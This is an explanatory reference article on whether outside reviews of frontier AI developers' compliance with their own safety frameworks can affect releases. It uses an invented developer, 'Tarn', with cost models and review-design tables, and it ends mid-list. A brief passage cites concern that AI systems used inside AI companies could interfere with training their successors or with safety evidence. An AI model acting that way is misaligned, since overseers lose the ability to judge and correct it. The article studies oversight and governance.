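# Can third-party checks on whether AI developers follow their own procedures constrain what they release?

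## What does a check on procedure cover?

In a procedural check, an outside party examines whether an AI developer followed its own published safety procedures. The companies concerned are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws set different thresholds for which developers they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

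Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, which safeguards it applies and who decides on release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are both frameworks of this kind. METR, a research institute that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one as of December 2025.

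### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, the company will put certain protections in place before it goes further. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contained thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

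The frameworks then set out when each company will test its models. Microsoft commits to a preliminary assessment of covered models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims for quarterly evaluations. Google DeepMind assesses risk before the first external release of a new model, and again when a later version gains meaningful new capabilities. The testers' effort matters as much as the timing, because a test done with little effort makes a model look less capable than it is. Seven of the twelve companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, a practice called elicitation.

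Safeguards come in two main forms. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the company's controls. Others govern the product through filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of use, and limits on who gets access. Nine frameworks describe conditions under which the company would halt a deployment, and eight do so for development.

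Finally, someone has to sign off, and at Anthropic, Cohere and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, the people with the final say are insiders. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, give final approval. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. G42 has a governance board of four of its own officers to oversee its frontier models.

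The sign-off covers deployment decisions, meaning whether to release a model to the public or use it inside the company, when to do so, and with which safeguards. Outsiders easily overlook internal use because it happens without a public launch, but a model that a company's own engineers rely on can do damage before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the concern that AI systems used heavily within AI companies could interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. OpenAI's framework also covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

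SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

### Three different questions

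Someone outside the company might want to know whether the developer followed its procedure, whether following that procedure would keep risk at an acceptable level, or whether a particular model is safe. People often conflate these questions under the phrase "independent safety review", but each requires different evidence and can have a different answer.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as an independent party's assessment of whether a company adheres to its framework, and distinguishes it from an adequacy review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is an example of adequacy work. It scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored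 highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. The paper acknowledges that written commitments may not match what a company does, so a developer's score doesn't show whether it follows its framework.

Judging whether a model is safe is a job for people who test it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, describes "robustness" assessments in which outside testers choose their own methods, including attempts to bypass the safeguards.

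A developer can follow its own procedure and still release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests missed. Suppose a developer called Tarn has only one biological test, a 300-question exam on laboratory work with pathogens. If a model scores above 70%, Tarn must add strict filters on biological questions. Otherwise, ordinary filters are enough. The head of safety and the chief executive must both sign a release form. Tarn's new model scores 61%, the safety team files the result, both officers sign, and Tarn releases the model with ordinary filters. Tarn doesn't know that the model can look at photographs of a failed experiment and talk a beginner through fixing it, which is help that beginners used to lack. The exam missed this ability because it included no photographs or failed experiments.

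| Review | What the reviewer examines | What the reviewer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural compliance | Test records, dates, the release form | Tarn ran the promised exam on the final version before release, applied its threshold correctly and obtained both signatures. No exceptions. |
| Adequacy | The framework and the reasoning behind it | The exam measures recall and misses practical help. Tarn cannot show why 70% is the right line. It should rewrite the test. |
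| Safety of the model | The model itself, in conditions like those of real use | With the model's help, beginners complete dangerous steps that they fail without it. Ordinary filters do not prevent this. Tarn should restrict access. |

The compliance reviewer has done the job properly, but the headline "Tarn passes independent safety review" would still mislead readers. The flaw in the exam is also realistic. The Frontier Model Forum gives nearly the same example to explain why outsiders should examine test design, noting that questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon.

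A developer can also depart from its procedures without adding much risk. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed its shortfalls on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, though it was assessing itself. A strict compliance reviewer would record all of these as departures from procedure, even though a three-day delay is little evidence of danger and a weak test might have hidden an important capability.

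Anthropic's policy commits it to commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it adhered to the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Under the version in force from July 2026, a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report (Anthropic's periodic public account of the dangers of its models) appeared on schedule, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted text. The review would not cover whether those two officers judged the danger correctly. Under a separate arrangement in the policy, outside experts comment on the quality of the reasoning in the Risk Reports. METR has already published reviews of this second type, including one of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

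In practice, the line between procedure and substance is less clear than Anthropic's sentence suggests. OpenAI's framework, in the wording that METR reproduces, commits the company not to deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. To check that commitment, a reviewer must either decide how much risk is too much, which is a judgement about adequacy, or confirm only that someone at OpenAI made that decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use vague phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

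### Reviews, audits and the people who carry them out

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from compliance audits. A review typically concerns a voluntary standard, often one the organisation set for itself. An audit typically concerns legal obligations, follows a more formal process and gives a higher level of assurance. By these definitions, Anthropic's annual check is a review, while the independent examinations that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of certain large online platforms and search engines are audits.

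The third party can be a government regulator or a body that the state credentials for the purpose, which California's SB 813 calls an independent verification organization. For voluntary reviews, Homewood and colleagues list the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), institutes that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and consulting, security, AI audit and law firms. An accountant knows how to verify that a signature is genuine and predates the release, while an evaluation institute is better placed to notice that the signed-off test was poor. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest a Big Four firm alone for a minimal review and a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious one.

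### Where the idea came from

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Eleven other companies later adopted their own frameworks.

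The push to make this general practice came in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. METR's index of the resulting frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI among signatories that had not yet produced one when METR compiled the index.

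A promise to let an outsider check adherence is rarer. Homewood and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and named two companies that had made one, Anthropic and G42. Anthropic's 2025 policy already contained the sentence about procedural compliance. In it, Anthropic added that it expected to revise the list of commitments under review because nobody had done this before for such policies. G42 launched its framework on 6 February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*) and said in its announcement that it would conduct internal governance audits and have annual external reviews to ensure compliance.

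California legislators tried to make the check compulsory. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. A milder clause in an early draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required an annual third-party report from 2030 on whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own protocol. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that lawmakers removed this clause before the bill passed. They kept the duty to publish a framework and comply with it.

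### Why check procedure alone?

A check on procedure could give Tarn a clean report, but people may still want one, partly because there is no agreed standard for judging whether a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities are lacking, so assessors design their studies differently and readers struggle to compare the results. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. An outsider who declares a model unsafe must therefore defend their own standard of safety, which the developer can reject. A compliance reviewer avoids this dispute by judging the company against its own stated procedures.

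The developer also knows far more than anyone else. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the staff who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including governments, customers, and the company's own directors and many of its employees. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum represents companies that outsiders would assess, so its view that external work can complement but not replace internal teams deserves some caution. However, Homewood and colleagues list no frontier developer among their affiliations, and they describe the same imbalance. It is easier for a newcomer to read records and interview staff than to work out independently what a model can do.

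These reasons explain why procedural checks are feasible, but how much a reader learns from one depends on how much the company wrote down. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, raised this problem early. That version replaced detailed lists of safeguards with a more general duty to make the case that the safeguards were good enough. The commentary accepted the change as reasonable, since exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance. But it pointed out that the change made the decision-making procedure much more important, and that this procedure was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding.

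## How can a finding about procedure affect a release?

When two executives make the final decision under a procedure, a reviewer's finding can change a release only by changing what they do or by reaching someone who can overrule them. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer with the flawed biology exam, also has a rule that outside testers get 14 days to attack the model's filters before every release. Tarn's sales team has promised a large customer the new model by the end of the month, so Tarn cancels the testing, which clearly breaches its procedure. The breach will affect the release only if five things are in place: a written commitment, evidence that the reviewer can see, a finding, someone who receives it, and a consequence that Tarn cares about.

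### From the check to the decision

The commitment has to be specific enough for a reviewer to apply. A reviewer can easily check whether testers had 14 days. If Tarn had promised "appropriate external testing", its managers could argue that an earlier round on an older version of the model was appropriate, and the reviewer would have no good reply. Many published frameworks contain wording this loose, so a reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues would replace optional clauses with conditions, so that a company which "may" consult outside experts would state when it must do so.

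The reviewer then needs evidence of what happened. Tarn's organisation chart and board minutes would show who was responsible for outside testing, but probably not that the testing never took place. The testers' access logs would show that, and so would an interview with the employee who cancelled their accounts. Employees may keep quiet, though, because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which groups of employees behaved dishonestly when they shared a reward, and note that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

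Even a cooperative company can leave things out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside verification for developers' safety claims and treats completeness as one of its hardest technical problems. An engineer can disable a safety feature with a small change that has large effects, and an auditor who never hears of the change will write a report that matches what the company disclosed but not the actual system.

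The reviewer then has to report the breach correctly and in time. A reviewer who hopes for next year's contract might call the missing test a minor exception. Reviewers can also wrongly accuse a company that complied. Even correct findings go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues say that some can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. The company may also dispute the finding. Under one arrangement that Homewood and colleagues describe, the developer acts only on the findings it agrees with, so Tarn could disagree with this one and not act on it.

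The executive who cancelled the test learns nothing new from a finding sent only to them. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees could see a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed as fair. Homewood and colleagues also consider less open arrangements, such as keeping the review entirely confidential or disclosing only that it took place. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps its reviews confidential, though a power plant may announce that it has had one. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to talk, but Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a company with no outside audience may have little incentive to fix what the reviewer found.

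Finally, the finding must have consequences. Homewood and colleagues set out three responses to a bad report. The company can carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most demanding package, which they call "comprehensive", uses the second response. Requiring full compliance before any release would give the strongest incentive to comply, but it would be expensive and inflexible, and it might turn employees against reviews. They also expect that a company in a hurry could make a quick, inadequate fix to end the delay.

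### Routes to the release decision

Much of the effect may come before anyone writes a finding. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they become more accountable to colleagues, managers and auditors. A Tarn manager who knows that a reviewer will ask for the access logs has a reason to insist on the 14 days, and can do so without accusing the sales team of anything. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. However, the research predates frontier safety frameworks, and the improvement may not last. Homewood and colleagues describe "review-time behavior", in which staff change their habits around the expected date of a review. Even a temporary improvement helps if the review accompanies a release, because that is when the company needs staff to follow its procedures.

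Some evidence suggests that developers act on what outsiders find before a launch. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in pre-release tests and that developers then addressed them. Those tests concerned the models' behaviour. If a check instead finds that someone skipped a step in a procedure, the only fix is to do the step, which takes time.

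A company's board can stop a release that executives want, but directors often know little about what happened inside the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer's detailed report should go to the board and similar bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The report could also help a safety team whose managers press it to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues regard such pressure as a structural problem when developers assess themselves.

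An annual review can come too late to affect a release. Anthropic and G42 have promised reviews about once a year, and Homewood and colleagues recommend the same interval in their two stronger packages. If Tarn's reviewer visits every March and Tarn releases the model in June, the directors will learn about the cancelled test nine months after the release. They could still discipline the executives or tighten the rules for the next model, but they could not prevent this release. A review before each planned release would inform them in time. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist that because it could delay releases.

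**Fines and lawsuits.** The standard economic account of punishment comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment should therefore reduce offences. Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction has the larger effect.

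Research on pollution supports the general idea. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007) concluded that inspections and penalties deter both the firm that receives them and other firms. He added, with less confidence, that the effect on other firms tends to fade and has limited reach. In a later review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) found that enforcement reduced emissions as well as violations. The kind of penalty seems to matter a great deal. Shimshack and Ward (2005) detected no effect on compliance from non-monetary sanctions, and found that an additional fine produced substantially more compliance than an additional inspection.

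That last result is discouraging for voluntary reviews, which end in a report and carry no fine. The comparison is imperfect, because a factory faces government inspectors and limits that it didn't write, and because a critical report on a famous AI company may do more damage than a warning letter to a paper mill. Homewood and colleagues also point out that if a review reveals that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly, the finding may help to establish negligence in a lawsuit. This gives executives a strong reason to act on such a finding, but it also gives those who have not yet commissioned a review a reason to avoid one.

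Customers, insurers and investors can punish a developer without waiting for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and government agencies to value audited models, because buyers can rely on a shared audit instead of each assessing the developer alone. They want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, although some have started to exclude AI harms from their coverage altogether.

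*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes customers' influence mathematically. Firms that build products on a developer's model bear costs when the model proves unsafe, so they will pay higher access fees for a safer one, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. Competition among those firms generally increases this investment. As for investors, Shimshack describes studies in which firms with poor environmental records had lower market values, and firms whose share prices fell released less toxic pollution afterwards.

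Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets will be enough. They say some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritise sales to businesses or even any outside release, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Procedural findings have a further weakness, because buyers mostly want to know about the product. A bank that would drop Tarn after a data leak may not care about a cancelled test if the model works well. Market pressure looks stronger when a buyer makes a clean report a condition of the contract, since the buyer then doesn't have to judge how serious the breach was.

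Homewood and colleagues note that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed. A developer that expects its competitors to skip their tests will feel pressure to skip its own. Published reviews could ease that pressure by showing that competitors are following their procedures.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a simplified version of this pressure. They paired participants, who chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round of a race. A Safe choice moved the player one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The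 maximum risk a player could reach was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered a prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but players facing a 60% maximum behaved no differently from those facing 90%. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In exploratory analysis, the researchers found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version, the odds were about 1.8 times as high with other factors at their baseline. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis.

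These patterns came from an unplanned search through the choices of 338 people in a game, so they are suggestive at best. If they also hold for companies, a clean report might calm a competitor, while a report that Tarn cancelled its test might persuade others to cancel theirs. A clean report also offers little reassurance if the framework behind it is weak, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues compared differ widely in strength. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers pay for audits, the responsible ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

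### A simple model of the choice

These routes all change what it costs a developer to break its procedure, and a small model can compare that cost with the costs of the alternatives. The model is this reference's own simplification, and all its numbers are invented. It compares costs as Becker does, but also includes the option of changing the rule. A developer has that option, unlike a burglar, because it wrote the rule itself.

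- *D* is the cost of the delay that the procedure demands.
- *p* is the chance that someone finds a breach and acts on it.
- *F* is the fine.
- *R* is the other losses after a breach, such as lost customers, a lawsuit or a lower valuation.
- *A* is the cost of amending the procedure, or of reinterpreting it so that the release complies.

Waiting costs *D*, releasing in breach costs *p*(*F* + *R*) on average, and amending the procedure costs *A*. A developer that cares only about money picks the cheapest option, so it follows the original procedure only if *D* is no greater than either *p*(*F* + *R*) or *A*.

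Suppose the 14-day delay costs Tarn $28 million, or $2 million a day. If someone finds a breach and acts on it, the breach costs Tarn $51 million, made up of a $1 million fine and $50 million in other losses.

| Can Tarn amend? | *p* | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of breach | Cost of amending | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | $28m | $51m | – | Wait |
| No | 0.5 | $28m | $25.5m | – | Release in breach |
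| Yes | 1 | $28m | $51m | $5m | Amend |
| Yes | 0.5 | $28m | $25.5m | $5m | Amend |

If Tarn cannot amend, better detection can lead it to wait. It waits once *p* reaches about 55%, which is $28 million divided by $51 million. That threshold is harder to reach than it sounds because *p* depends on most of the chain. Suppose the reviewer has an 85% chance of seeing the right evidence, of reporting it correctly and of reaching the right person, who then has an 85% chance of acting. If these chances are independent, *p* is only about 52%, so Tarn releases in breach even though each step usually works.

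The fine in this example equals only half a day of delay, so if Tarn faced the fine alone, it would release even when certain of being caught. Nearly all the pressure comes from *R*, the losses that customers, investors and courts impose. When *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* discusses regulation, it assumes perfect enforcement (*p* = 1) and sufficiently large fines (a large *F*), which rules out both uncertain detection and small fines.

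Once Tarn can amend for $5 million, raising *p* from 50% to 100% changes nothing, because amending is cheapest in both cases. To make Tarn wait, someone would have to raise *A* above $28 million as well. But if *p* were below about 10%, Tarn would breach without amending, since the expected cost of a breach would be less than $5 million. If a regulator raised *p* from 5% to 20%, Tarn would switch from a quiet breach to an amendment. The testers would still not get their 14 days, but the public could see the changed document.

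But readers may not notice the change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient standard, the developer's own account of the revision did not clearly identify what had changed. An amendment that few people notice does little harm to a developer's reputation, so these figures suggest that *A* is often low. They don't show that any developer amended its framework to escape a delay. Zhu also relied on an AI system for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

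Reinterpreting a rule can be even easier. If Tarn's rule had asked only for "appropriate" testing, its managers could have read the word loosely without publishing anything. Vague wording therefore makes a breach both harder to establish and easier to avoid.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats Tarn as one person who decides by calculation, but a real developer employs people who disagree with each other and who may care about the rule for its own sake. Research on pollution, safety and tax suggests that these differences matter. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a survey of work in all three areas, concludes that deterrence is important but cannot explain all environmental behaviour.

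Some breaches are unintentional. Shimshack describes a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not. The farmers who cared most may also have been more likely to learn the rules, but Shimshack cites later evidence that complexity itself leads to more violations. A reviewer who notices a forgotten deadline may be able to get the problem fixed without any threat. When Anthropic finished evaluations three days late, that breach could have been unintentional too.

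Professional norms can also partly substitute for a fine. Shimshack reports that, in a survey of 421 marinas and boatyards in the western United States, operators with conservative attitudes to government were 13% more likely to have significant concerns about regulatory action and 16% less likely to feel a duty to comply. Fear and duty were therefore separate motives, and one could be strong where the other was weak. An engineer at Tarn might refuse to sign a false release form even if nobody would check it. The model has no term for that refusal, though it could be enough to stop the release.

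Whether such an engineer is heard depends on who holds power in the company. Shimshack describes a detailed study of a large computer chip manufacturer where different groups defined environmental problems and their solutions very differently. Tarn's safety team and its sales team would probably disagree in the same way about what 14 days of testing is worth, and the $28 million figure reflects only the sales team's view. Homewood and colleagues suggest showing employees a lightly redacted version of the review, which would give the safety team something concrete to cite. In the model, staff who object or resign raise the cost of both a breach and an amendment. But employees who expect to gain from the launch may press for release instead.

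Some managers may also want to be bound. A chief executive who expects customers and investors to demand early releases may prefer a rule that is hard to change, because it gives them a reason to refuse. A high *A* is an advantage for this person. They may even commission the review themselves, so that colleagues cannot quietly drop the rule later. Brundage and colleagues similarly describe audits as a way to make credible commitments where trust is limited.

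A developer might also follow its own inconvenient rule to avoid a stricter one imposed by law. Shimshack discusses a theory that firms cut pollution voluntarily so that the public will not lobby for strict regulation, and he calls the evidence suggestive but not definitive. Similarly, Tarn might accept a $28 million delay if openly breaking its rule would make legislators more likely to impose a longer delay on every future model.

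## How is a compliance review carried out?

A developer like Tarn that wants to prove it follows an inconvenient rule can commission a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues divide the planning into six questions and give minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that evaluates AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
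| What do they see? | Structural evidence, such as organisation charts | Structural and procedural evidence, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical evidence |
| How do they judge compliance? | Grade the framework's text as it stands | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for selected bodies | A summary, with private detailed results for selected bodies |
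| What follows a failure? | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company can combine options from different columns, but some combinations make little sense. If the reviewer sees only organisation charts, an evaluation firm has little to add, and the reviewer cannot test a detailed list of controls. Homewood and colleagues think that leading developers could follow either of the first two columns in their first review.

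### Choosing the reviewer

No type of firm has every quality a reviewer needs. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly on risk management, experience of compliance reviews, public reputation and handling of secrets, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research rate highly on AI knowledge and reputation but low on compliance reviews, because they had never carried one out. Law firms fall in between, but they have the advantage that attorney-client privilege can protect what they learn in many jurisdictions. This may encourage staff to speak frankly, but it could also help a company keep a bad finding out of court.

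A company that wants both kinds of expertise can hire two firms separately, a consortium, or one lead firm that subcontracts to others. With separate contracts or a consortium, employees may not know who is responsible for what. Big Four firms already subcontract to specialists for other audits, so the lead-firm model would be familiar to them. Brundage and colleagues also want one lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions.

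Even two firms together may lack the expertise for a review. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. Checking dates and signatures takes less expertise, but reviewers still have to know which records should exist.

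### What the reviewer sees

One more promise illustrates how the four tiers of evidence differ. Tarn promises in its framework to keep each model's safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In January, Tarn released a model with a safety case that relied partly on the model's inability to browse the web. Tarn's engineers added a browsing tool in June, but nobody updated the safety case.

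| Tier | Typical sources | What the reviewer learns about Tarn | What a reviewer with only this tier would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, managers' signed statements | Tarn put two people in charge of the safety case, and the board approved it | That nobody updated it |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, request tickets | A manager approved the browsing tool in June, but the safety case dates from January | Why this happened, and anything that staff settled in conversation |
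| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs of a task from start to finish | Engineers think that small changes don't need a safety-case check | Whether the tool works as staff describe, and changes that they forgot or hid |
| Technical | System logs, evaluation results, monitoring tools, the model itself | The tool went live for every customer, although the manager had approved it only for a trial group | Who should have updated the safety case, and why they didn't |

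A reviewer limited to structural evidence would probably pass Tarn. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reviews relying on documents have a similar weakness, because documents describe the intended design and may contain little about how a system operates. Chiodo, quoted by Krywko, thinks giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says. Homewood and colleagues' middle package therefore looks much stronger than their minimalist one, because it adds the paper trail and interviews.

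Companies limit the evidence they share partly because reviewers can leak or misuse it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They report that in one case an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a flaw during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in a monitored room and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Some technical evidence carries little risk because it comes from questioning a model already on sale, which anyone can do.

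OpenAI has agreed to give outsiders much more access, through agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, their staff may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from different stages of training, and may talk to the researchers responsible. However, they will mainly study how the models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards work, so they could have all this access and never check whether OpenAI followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the OpenAI framework they graded required outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether OpenAI followed the framework.

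### Turning a promise into a test

The simplest way to judge compliance is to grade the published sentence directly. Tarn's reviewer would read "the safety case will stay accurate after release", look at the evidence and mark Tarn compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Outsiders can easily understand the result because it matches the published text, but two reviewers could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. One might mark Tarn non-compliant because the safety case contains a false statement, while another might choose partially compliant because every other statement is still true.

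Real frameworks can also be unclear about what counts as compliance. In its 2024 review of its own conduct, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing autonomy. It thought the new tasks were better, but the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment for the change. Anthropic counted this as a shortfall, although an outside reviewer could reasonably have decided either way.

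Scoring in percentages still requires judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' commitments to external audit at 90% for G42, 75% for Anthropic, 25% for Cohere and 10% for Microsoft. Like their overall framework scores, these figures measure only the companies' written commitments.

A control framework replaces the sentence with specific steps, so that a reviewer can check whether staff took each one. Before the review, the company or a firm it hires lists the intended outcome and the controls that should produce it. Homewood and colleagues illustrate the method with the safety-case promise and five controls. The table applies those controls to Tarn, with invented results for a year in which it released twelve updates.

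| Control | What the reviewer examines | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Two named people monitor the safety case | Their appointment emails, and an interview with each | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol and the two latest incident tickets | Yes |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Twenty complaints, traced through the system | Yes |
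| Staff review the threat model (their account of how the AI model could cause harm) every quarter | Minutes of four reviews | Yes |
| The monitors meet after each release to check the safety case | Minutes of twelve meetings | No. Three meetings did not happen, including June's |

Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective. They do not specify how many controls to test or what the pass mark should be, and both can change the result. If Tarn's reviewer tests three of the five controls, there is a 60% chance that the check-in meetings are among them. If the reviewer then asks for the minutes of four of the twelve meetings, there is a 75% chance that the sample includes at least one of the three missing meetings. The reviewer therefore has about a 45% chance of finding the breach, even if Tarn has not falsified its records and the reviewer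 makes no mistakes.

Testing all five controls and asking for all twelve sets of minutes takes the reviewer some extra reading but raises the chance to 100%. Sampling makes sense for an accountant with millions of bank transactions, but a developer usually has few enough releases for a reviewer to check them all.

The score can mislead even when the reviewer checks everything. Tarn has four of its five controls in place (80%) and held nine of its twelve meetings (75%). Both figures look respectable, but a reader could not learn from either that the monitors missed the June meeting, when they might have noticed that the safety case was now wrong. A useful report would list each missed step, its date and what depended on it. Tarn could also score five out of five with a false safety case if the monitors met in June, overlooked the browsing tool and filed their minutes. The reviewer would have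 to read the safety case to learn whether it is accurate, because the controls only show whether staff took steps that should keep it accurate.

Whoever writes the controls decides how hard the test is. If Tarn wrote "the monitors meet as needed" instead of "the monitors meet after each release", it would almost never fail the test. Homewood and colleagues leave the drafting to the company or its contractor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for success, because a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. It is harder to give reviewers that freedom in a compliance review, which measures a company against its own rules. As a compromise, the reviewer could approve the list of controls before testing begins.

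The third method uses a process-maturity framework, which grades how reliably a company does something. Homewood and colleagues take a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors and apply it to a commitment to forecast model capabilities. For Tarn's safety case, the levels might look like this:

1. Staff update the safety case when someone happens to notice a problem.
2. Tarn has a written process and a regular cycle of checks.
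3. Staff carry out the process consistently, and managers use the results in their decisions.
4. Tarn measures its performance, for example by counting the days between a change to the model and an update to the safety case.
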